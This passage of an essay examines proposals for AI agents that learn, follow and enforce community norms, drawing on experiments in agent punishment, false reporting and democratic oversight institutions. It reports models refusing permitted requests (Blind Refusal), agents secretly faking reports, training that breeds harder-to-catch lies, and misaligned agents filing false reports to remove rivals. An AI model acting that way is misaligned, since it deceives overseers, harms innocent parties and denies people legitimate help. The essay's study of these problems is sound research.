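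The comparison with honesty is also a little unfair, because dishonesty is nearly always bad, whereas a democracy needs independent people, including jurors who hold out against the other eleven. A model that leans towards community may also still be unable to tell a judge's order from an official's wish, as a purchasing agent would need to. The paper acknowledges that its test measures internal representation, not conduct. The models are also several generations old.

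### Conforming to a tyranny

Suppose a government makes it an offence to listen to foreign news and expects people to report neighbours who do. Most people go along out of fear. A normatively competent agent there would soon work out what people punish, and a compliant one would report the neighbours. Its sanction regret would be zero, because failing to report is punishable under the classification scheme and the agent always reports. The formula does not take into account whether the scheme is good.

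Leibo and colleagues discuss such cases as "pathological appropriateness". Good manners can keep people from talking about politics, and so from discovering how many others dislike the regime. Slave-owning societies also had standards of proper conduct. The theory of silly rules adds to the concern, because a group that can enforce almost any arbitrary rule can enforce a cruel one in the same way.

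Current models already defer to bad rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) tested 18 model versions from seven families for the tendency that Lazar describes. The models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting round rules that didn't deserve obedience. They engaged with the reasons that undermined the rule in 57.5% of cases, but doing so made them little more likely to help.

By watching how people behave, an agent with normative competence might notice that nobody has enforced a ridiculous by-law in forty years and stop treating it as binding. This competence would not help it with an unjust rule that people enforce enthusiastically.

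Hadfield and her co-authors don't want agents to support every kind of order. They set two conditions for a democratic one: its members have equal worth, and they can reshape its institutions. They also write of agents avoiding and taking part in "fair" punishment, and want agents to be able to tell deliberate challenges to a norm from mistakes. After the 2025 talk, an audience member worried that institutions full of AI agents could drift away from what people want. Hadfield replied that agents can be aligned with human institutions without helping to run them, for example by voting or sitting on juries, and that people should decide through their own institutions whether agents may change norms. She also conceded that institutions can go badly wrong, citing the free-speech rights that let American corporations spend money on politics.

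This reply makes the goal clear, but not how an agent would reach it. As in the boycott, watching the neighbours wouldn't teach the agent equal worth. Smith's spectator has the same problem. If the spectator knows only the community's standards, the spectator of a white shopkeeper in Mississippi in 1900 would approve when the shopkeeper turned Black customers away. If he knows better than the community, he must have got his standards from somewhere else.

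So somebody has to build equal worth into the agent beforehand, which makes it a fixed value of the kind that Hadfield and her co-authors criticise other approaches for relying on. They can probably accept this, because giving an agent a few fixed principles and the ability to learn everything else is still very different from trying to write down all of a society's norms. But aligning agents to living norms still leaves open who chooses those principles.

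An agent would also need a way to tell when it was in a bad social order. It could check whether people criticise the rule in public, whether those who suffer under it can appeal, and whether people talk about it differently in private. Where nobody ever criticises the government, the agent should treat silence as very weak evidence of approval. None of these signs is decisive, and many real cases are mixed. Mississippi in 1900, for example, was part of a country whose constitution promised equal protection of the laws. An agent would need the kind of moral reasoning that the MINT Lab studies to see what was wrong there.

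### Breaches nobody sees

An agent that can predict which behavior people will punish can also tell what they will fail to notice. Wynn and colleagues warn that models able to learn a group's unspoken conventions could make deceptive conformity and manipulation easier. The operator of a malicious swarm, for example, could use such a model to pass its accounts off as members of the group.

Hadfield and her co-authors answer that competence isn't enough, so they also ask for compliance, which they define as following the rules even when a breach would go undiscovered. This definition is right, but it doesn't explain how to produce an agent that meets it. They do suggest that agents should recognize that a stable order helps them reach their own goals. That is a good reason not to break rules openly, since an open breach can make others doubt whether the rules still hold, but a poor reason not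 to break them secretly, because a breach that nobody notices leaves everyone's confidence intact. An agent that never fakes spoilage needs a disposition to be honest even when lying would benefit it, and that has to come from its training.

Measuring compliance is difficult for the same reason. In *NormGym* the computer records every breach, but in the valley somebody would have to inspect the fruit. The chain could send an inspector to a random 5% of the orchards where its agent reports spoilage. If the agent faked 50 reports, the chance of catching at least one would be about 92%. This works because inspectors can check the fruit without relying on the agent's account. It would be much harder to check whether an agent had dropped a supplier over late deliveries or because an official had asked it to, since the evidence might be the agent's own explanation. Retraining the agent on the lies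 that inspectors caught could also teach it to tell lies that are harder to catch.

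## Punishment by AI agents and the institutions that would guide it

Inspectors can check only a small share of what an AI agent does. The firms and agents that deal with it every day see much more, and communities have long relied on people in that position to notice and punish rule-breakers. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want AI agents to do this too. Of their eight premises, this is probably the hardest to accept, because people would have to let software punish them.

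### Refusing to deal

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes that agents should penalise those who break a community's norms, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. Otherwise, it argues, as software replaces human customers, there will be less pressure to obey on firms like the supplier that obeyed a court only because enough customers would have left if it hadn't. Agents would also discipline one another this way. An agent known for taking bribes or ignoring court orders would lose contracts, which would give its principal a reason to correct it.

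Hadfield and her co-authors don't want agents to act as citizens with political causes, so the penalties shouldn't enforce partisan norms that lack broad agreement or a basis in legal rights. On this view, an agent could stop dealing with a company that ignores a ruling, but not with one whose owner only complains about it. Some companies would fall in between, such as one that pays for advertisements urging others to ignore the ruling.

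Software already penalises people in small ways. Leibo and colleagues point out that chatbots refuse requests, challenge users' premises and sometimes lecture them, and that an AI teacher would have to correct disruptive children. They worry about who decides what deserves a rebuke. A government could require every chatbot to scold people for impoliteness, which they find rather dystopian. They also consider the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that elected governments may legitimately try to change norms, as in campaigns against smoking, provided nobody ends up worse off. A boycott deliberately makes a firm worse off, so it needs a different justification, presumably that the firm broke a rule that a legitimate body had made.

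An agent also has milder options. It could tell the purchasing manager about a supplier's unpaid court judgment and let the manager decide, or it could prefer suppliers with clean records when offers are otherwise equal. Warnings keep people in charge, but a manager with thousands of suppliers may stop reading them.

### Whether agents punish, and whom

Research on artificial agents that punish one another predates the current language models. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) used simple agents that learn by trial and error. In the game described in the 2020 version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, agents move around a grid eating berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, but the poison acts only 100 steps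 later, after which every berry is worth 1 point. This delay makes it very hard for an agent to work out which berry was to blame.

In some versions of the game, eating the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats one changes colour to the others, and whoever hits it with a "punishing beam" gains 15 points while the offender loses 35. An agent that hits an innocent one loses 20 points, so punishing gains points on average only if more than four hits in seven land on offenders. The taboo helped the agents because the punishment came soon after the offence, while the poison took effect later. The game's silly rule, a taboo on a harmless berry, helped by giving the agents more practice at punishing.

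The game marked offenders for those agents and gave the agents a bounty for punishing them. A purchasing agent has neither advantage. A buyer who drops a cheap supplier usually loses money and may be wrong about what the supplier did.

Language models might punish without a bounty, since they have learned about fairness from human writing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Corrupted by Reasoning* by having seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game that Gürerk and colleagues designed for people. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens, joins one of two groups and decides how much to put into that group's pot. The pot grows by 60% and the group's members share it equally. If all seven join the same group, an agent gets back only about 23% of each token it contributes, so it has the usual incentive to let the others contribute instead.

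Members of one group can also reward or punish each other. They each receive another 20 tokens and can spend one to give another member one token or take three away. If everyone contributes fully and nobody spends anything on sanctions, each member of this group earns 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments for each reward |
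|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | Nearly 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

People sustained cooperation mostly through punishment, while Llama relied almost entirely on rewards. Models trained to reason at length before answering often cooperated poorly. In 69% of its decisions, o1-mini contributed at most a quarter of its tokens. The reason given in its output was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

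The paper's title blames reasoning, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. Its contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the high setting and o1-preview had only one run each. At the high setting, it also earned less than a group in which nobody contributed, probably in part because every token spent on punishment destroys four. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

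Giving models the option to punish doesn't reliably help them cooperate. In a similar game, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that the option lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine small open-weight models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of model agents at every size tested. How much punishment an agent received in one round barely predicted how much it dealt out in the next.

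In other experiments, models seem too eager to punish. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents running on four models with 1,159 adults. Each participant watched someone divide 30 points with a stranger, and could then pay up to 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished more as the division became less fair and less as punishing cost more. The models punished far more often than people did. Their punishment jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, and stayed high for more unequal splits. Asking the models to report their emotions first made them punish even more.

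These results may differ because players in Liu and colleagues' game could only punish or let the matter pass, whereas those in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game could also reward, which the models preferred. Small changes in wording can also matter. In another game, Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order of the same two actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Developers can't assume that an agent has absorbed a human sense of proportion. If it will penalise suppliers, someone has to specify how severely, so that a day's delay in paying a judgment doesn't bring the same response as years of defiance.

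### False reports

So far the agents in these games have known exactly what others did. In a market they would rely partly on reports, and Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when some of the reporters are dishonest. They built three settings:

- **Social media marketing:** 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, forbid deceptive claims and discriminatory content.
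- **Chatbot services:** agents answer the same request in pairs, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies and forbid harmful content, among other things.
- **Fishing:** 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish, and the stock can collapse if they take too many. The rules follow a United Nations code on responsible fishing.

Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and agents could report one another for breaking the rules. Half of the agents were good and half bad. Some of the bad ones ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing or fishing. Others had instructions to win at all costs, sometimes with a hint or an explicit order to abuse the reporting system. A separate model judged whether each agent had broken a rule.

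At first, a single report permanently removed an agent, and bad agents soon used this against their competitors. In marketing and chatbot services, the bad agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed far more false reports than good agents did, although nobody had taught them to. Good agents in these services were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Only bad agents mentioned in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a rival.

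The exception was fishing, where bad agents of the same kind mostly filed accurate reports, probably because overfishing harms everyone who shares the lake, so reporting it served their own interests. The reports became unreliable again when the bad agents were told to win at all costs, and most of the agents in the lake were gone within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four better rules. A small model can check each report before anyone is removed, but liars can keep filing reports for free. Removing anyone whose report fails the check stops the liars, along with good agents who make an honest mistake. The other two rules give each reporter a reputation, starting at two thirds:

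reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + penalty)

*v* is the number of reports by the agent that the checker has upheld. In the simpler version, the penalty is the number of the agent's reports that the checker has rejected. The checker investigates an agent only once the reports against it, each weighted by the reporter's reputation, add up to two thirds. A single report from a newcomer is enough to trigger an investigation, while agents that habitually lie gradually lose their influence.

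This simpler rule lets a liar hide false reports among true ones. Ye and Steinhardt's best version therefore penalizes each false report more than the last. If the first penalty is 3, the second is 6, the third 9 and so on. The table shows the resulting reputations, with a flat penalty of 3 for comparison.

| Upheld reports | Rejected reports | Penalty of 1 each | Penalty of 3 each | Escalating penalty |
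|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Under the simplest rule, an agent that lies once for every two true reports keeps the same reputation as a newcomer forever. The escalating rule would soon require four such agents to trigger a check, and later six. An honest agent that makes one mistake in eleven reports loses little.

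The three settings and four kinds of bad agent made 12 combinations. Ye and Steinhardt scored each rule by how well it removed violators while sparing the others, with 1 meaning no better than chance. In five of the 12 combinations, removing everyone who was reported scored below 1. The escalating rule came first or second in 11, with scores from 1.77 to 4.47. Removing failed reporters did much better against agents with orders to abuse the system. Among the chatbots, it scored 6.83 against such agents but only 0.72 when the bad agents had no such orders. A platform that doesn't know which kind of bad agent it faces would do better with the escalating rule.

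The escalating rule still removes some innocent agents, and the design gives them no way to appeal. Ye and Steinhardt also warn that an adversary could attack the model that checks reports, but they didn't test such an attack. Their agents were simply good or bad, whereas most real firms obey some rules and bend others.

Some designs don't rely on reports. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a scheme by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an automated monitor checks market signals for collusion and a controller increases penalties step by step. This avoids false reports from competitors but gives whoever runs the monitor a great deal of power.

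### Mistakes, blacklists and private power

Even a fairly accurate agent can punish many innocent firms, because most firms are innocent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 suppliers have defied a court. An agent identifies 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 firms. If it drops every supplier it flags, just over half of those it drops will be innocent.

If customers' agents share a model, a mistake by that model would make them all drop the same innocent supplier at once. Shared blacklists spread errors in the same way. Leibo and colleagues recall that during the GamerGate harassment campaign, social media users set up services such as BlockTogether to share lists of abusive accounts. The lists let ordinary people enforce a norm when the platform wouldn't, and someone listed by mistake could still speak to everyone who didn't use the list. But a small supplier listed by mistake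 might go out of business before it learned that the list existed, if most purchasing agents followed it.

Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, distinguishes penalising a breach from making it impossible. For agents that run heating, energy and transport, he writes that an independent computer model of a building could block a dangerous command before it takes effect. But the model may be wrong, so he wants someone to audit it, declare its margin of error, and provide reasons, appeals and remedies when it wrongly blocks a command.

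Blocking all purchases from firms that defy courts seems a bad idea. If a payment network refused every purchase from a blacklisted supplier, customers who thought the list was wrong could not act on that judgment. A boycott leaves each customer that choice, which is valuable if the government or the list's owner is abusing its power. There is also no physical test for whether a firm has defied a court, as there is for whether a command would overheat a building.

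Private power remains a problem even if the facts are right. A company that supplies agents to half the retailers in a country could change a default setting and harm a supplier more than a court fine would, without answering to anybody. This is a reason for much narrower enforcement than "punish norm violators" suggests. Agents could refuse to deal with a firm only when it has not obeyed a final, public finding, tell it why, resume once it complies, and let their principals overrule them. That would leave out much of the informal disapproval on which Hadfield and her co-authors think democracy depends, such as disgust at an employer who sacks workers to please a politician before any court has ruled. People would have to keep expressing that disapproval themselves.

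### Institutions that agents could consult

An agent that punishes only on the basis of public findings must be able to find them, and one that also punishes without such findings needs much more guidance. Hadfield and her co-authors suggest adapting three kinds of existing digital institution.

Certificate authorities are organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, so that a browser can warn its user about an impostor. They could vouch for AI agents too, and certify that an agent respects legal requirements or has been trained in local standards of civility. Two agents could check each other's certificates before doing business, and an authority could withdraw a certificate after a breach. But certifying conduct is much harder than certifying identity. Current certificate systems can't test how an agent behaves, and a developer could update an agent the day after it passed. Hadfield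 and her co-authors therefore want a way to confirm that the agent running is the one that was certified.

Reputation networks, like the ratings on shopping sites, would record what each agent has done. Ye and Steinhardt's experiments suggest that these networks would also need to track the honesty of the people and agents who supply the ratings.

A hash registry is a list of short codes, each computed from a known file, that can be used to recognise copies of those files. Organisations such as Thorn help platforms use these registries to find and remove images of child sexual abuse. Hadfield and her co-authors suggest that parents and teachers could use similar registries to control what an AI tutor may show to children, or that agents could use them to check whether a post or image is authentic. Registries are useful for checking whether something matches a listed item, but an agent couldn't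 use one to judge whether a supplier's excuse for late payment is reasonable. A government could also censor its critics by adding their pamphlets to a registry.

For questions of judgement, the essay proposes new bodies called Model Specification Institutions. A democratic procedure would determine how each one chooses its members, much as law governs the choice of judges and juries. AI developers picked the participants in earlier public input exercises, but they wouldn't do so here. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels and digital juries would write a document setting out how agents should behave. The institution would then produce examples of right and wrong conduct for developers to train on, and a reward model that scores an agent's behaviour against the document. It would also run an online service that agents could consult when unsure.

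### One query, from agent to jury

Suppose a retailers' association has set up such an institution, and its document commits members' agents not to give in to political pressure when choosing suppliers. A local official writes to one retailer's agent, urging it to drop a supplier.

If the official wants to punish the supplier for opposing his re-election, the agent can decide from the document alone. If he alleges that the supplier underpays its workers, the agent keeps buying and sends a query containing the message, the sender's position and the supplier's record. The essay also proposes a state service for looking up court orders, which in this case shows an open complaint but no ruling.

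According to the essay, the institution could either put the question to a human jury at once or use software that predicts what such a jury would decide, with staff regularly checking the predictions against real verdicts. A sensible institution would probably combine the two. If the software predicts that nearly every jury would reach the same answer, it replies within seconds. If it predicts that juries would split, as they might here, a human jury hears the case.

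The jurors would need to hear the supplier's side, which the official's letter leaves out. Suppose they decide that the retailer shouldn't drop a supplier over an official's unproven allegation, but may ask the supplier for its payroll records. The agent keeps buying, asks for the records and tells the purchasing manager what happened. The verdict becomes one of the examples, so an agent that receives a similar letter next month gets an answer at once. If a court later rules against the supplier, the agent should ask again because the facts have changed.

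Leibo and colleagues stress that courts tell juries to apply the law and set aside their own preferences, so that any competent jury would reach the same decision. Some alignment researchers use "jury" for a group whose preferences they collect and combine, which is closer to an opinion poll. For this kind of query, it seems better to ask jurors what the association's document requires, even if they dislike it, so that what happens to a supplier doesn't depend on who is on the jury.

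The institution could test this by sending some cases to two human juries. If the juries agree 80% of the time, software that matches a jury 80% of the time is performing about as well as can be expected. If they agree only half the time on a yes-or-no question, the document is too vague for better software to help.

### Who pays, who is bound and who is in control

Human juries are expensive. If an institution receives a million queries a day and a jury of 12 costs $600 per case, hearing every case would cost $600 million a day. Sending one case in 10,000 to a jury would cost $60,000 a day, or 6 cents a query, which a large retailer might be willing to pay. But software would then answer the other 9,999, and the institution's claim to express the community's judgement would depend on how well its staff choose the cases that juries hear.

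Funding also creates pressure. A body funded by fees from retailers has a reason to please them, as a rating agency has a reason to please the companies it rates. A tax-funded body depends on politicians who may want to know which of their opponents' suppliers agents will stop using. A levy fixed several years in advance might protect the body better than annual grants or fees, because nobody could cut its income after an unwelcome verdict.

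An association's institution would bind only its members. Hadfield and her co-authors see this as respecting retailers' freedom, and place it in the tradition of American voluntary associations. They expect some retailers to join because customers trust members or because supervising an agent themselves is more trouble. But the retailers with the most to gain from ignoring courts have the least reason to join, and the suppliers that members' agents might drop have no vote. Competition law in many countries also restricts agreements among competitors to refuse to deal with someone. An association that uses its document to tell agents "don't give in to political pressure" should be within the law, but one that circulates a list of suppliers to avoid may not be.

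A state could make rules that bind everyone. The essay compares this to banking law, which requires banks to keep adequate capital and forbids them to serve criminals or companies that haven't registered properly. Similarly, a legislature could require agents to obey the law and to avoid partners who don't. Every retailer's agent would then help enforce the law, so safeguards for people it wrongly refuses would matter at least as much as the rule itself.

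The hardest problem is capture, in which a faction or a company takes control of the institution. A party that has packed the courts could also pack the panel that writes the document. Outsiders could organise to influence the institution, as when a group of users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to say offensive things. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system delay acting on new norms until they pass tests, even if it has already learned them. An institution could likewise publish each change to its document some months before agents act on it. Choosing members by lot for short terms would make bribing them harder, but permanent staff would still frame the questions members consider.

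Several competing institutions would be harder to capture than one. But a boycott needs a single standard to work, and a would-be autocrat would most like to control that standard. The best compromise may be a single authority on facts, such as whether a court order is in force, and several on matters of judgement.

There is a little evidence that rules and procedures change how AI agents govern themselves. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a society of 17 agents, including citizens, legislators, a prime minister, a journalist and a mediator. The agents had fictional traumas and hidden agendas, and faced a budget crisis and a water shortage over ten sessions. Srinivasan and Patapati varied the voting system, the constitution and the way agents debated, then scanned the agents' statements for signs of clinging to power, such as proposals to silence the opposition.

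| Arrangement | Power-seeking score | Policies enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Weak charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2 |
| Charter of explicit principles, free debate | 0.92 | 6 |
| Charter of explicit principles, AI mediator | 0.45 | 9 |

The principles halved the score, and a mediator that looked for compromises halved it again. This fits the view that agents need both a document and a procedure for applying it. But the score came from rules for spotting self-serving language, and the charter told legislators to put public welfare first, so the agents may have learned to change their language more than their behavior. The researchers ran each arrangement only a few times, and all three in the table used the same voting system. They also wrote the charter themselves, so the experiment can't show whether an institution that people control would resist capture.

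### What each body would have to do

Legislatures would have the most to do. A good start would be to publish court records in a form that software can read reliably, since agents need to find judgments to respect them and the state already holds the information. Legislatures would then have to decide whether agents must act on these records or merely may, who pays when an agent wrongly drops a supplier, and how quickly that supplier can get a hearing. Agents act so quickly that a remedy a year later would often come too late.

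Registering AI agents as legal persons would help when nobody can tell who is responsible for them. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system whose owner hides behind a company in a country with strict corporate secrecy. They suggest the law could require certain systems to register as legal persons, as corporations do, so that courts have something to penalise. This goes further than O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to give agents legal duties without making them persons with rights. However, fining a registered agent deters nobody unless the agent has money or its owner wants to keep it running.

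Standards bodies would need to settle how an agent proves its identity, how another agent checks that the certified version is the one running, and what a query to a Model Specification Institution should contain. They should also require the makers of any automated checker to publish its error rates, including how often it accuses the innocent, since a checker with 99% overall accuracy can still falsely accuse many suppliers when it screens 10,000 of them.

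Trade associations could begin sooner because they need no new law to write a standard for their own members. They should include suppliers and customers in writing it and start with conduct that nearly everyone condemns, such as an agent accepting payments into its own wallet.

Developers would have to train agents to recognise when they need guidance, consult an outside institution and accept its answer even when the developer would have answered differently. They should also test agents alongside dishonest ones, as Ye and Steinhardt did, because an agent that reports honestly among honest agents may be helpless against competitors that lie. They would also have to keep records that show outsiders why an agent refused a supplier.

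Much of this was still at the proposal stage in early 2026. In February, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) wrote in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* that people most often proposed identity, registration and licensing systems as the solution. They thought societies still lacked institutions for assigning responsibility when agents' decisions have collective consequences. Private contracts such as Target's terms settle some disputes over money, but they don't help a supplier that an agent has blacklisted. Ghoroghi adds that AI regulation mostly puts duties on the providers and users of individual systems, and doesn't yet address harm that arises when several agents, each obeying its own rules, share the same infrastructure.

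Almeida and his co-authors also object that, if only software is fast enough to govern software, each new layer of control in these proposals leaves less room for human judgement. They want people to lead audits of agents, and developers to record the goals that people give the agents so that responsibility can be traced to a person. They prefer local experiments under human supervision to large central schemes, and cite GovAI, an Australian platform where public servants try out AI tools in a controlled setting.

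A Model Specification Institution could start that way too. One state could open its small claims register to agents, and one trade association could run a jury service for its members, with a person reviewing every refusal for the first year. By the end of that year, they would know how many suppliers had paid their judgments sooner, how many agents had accused the wrong firm, and how long it took to correct each mistake.
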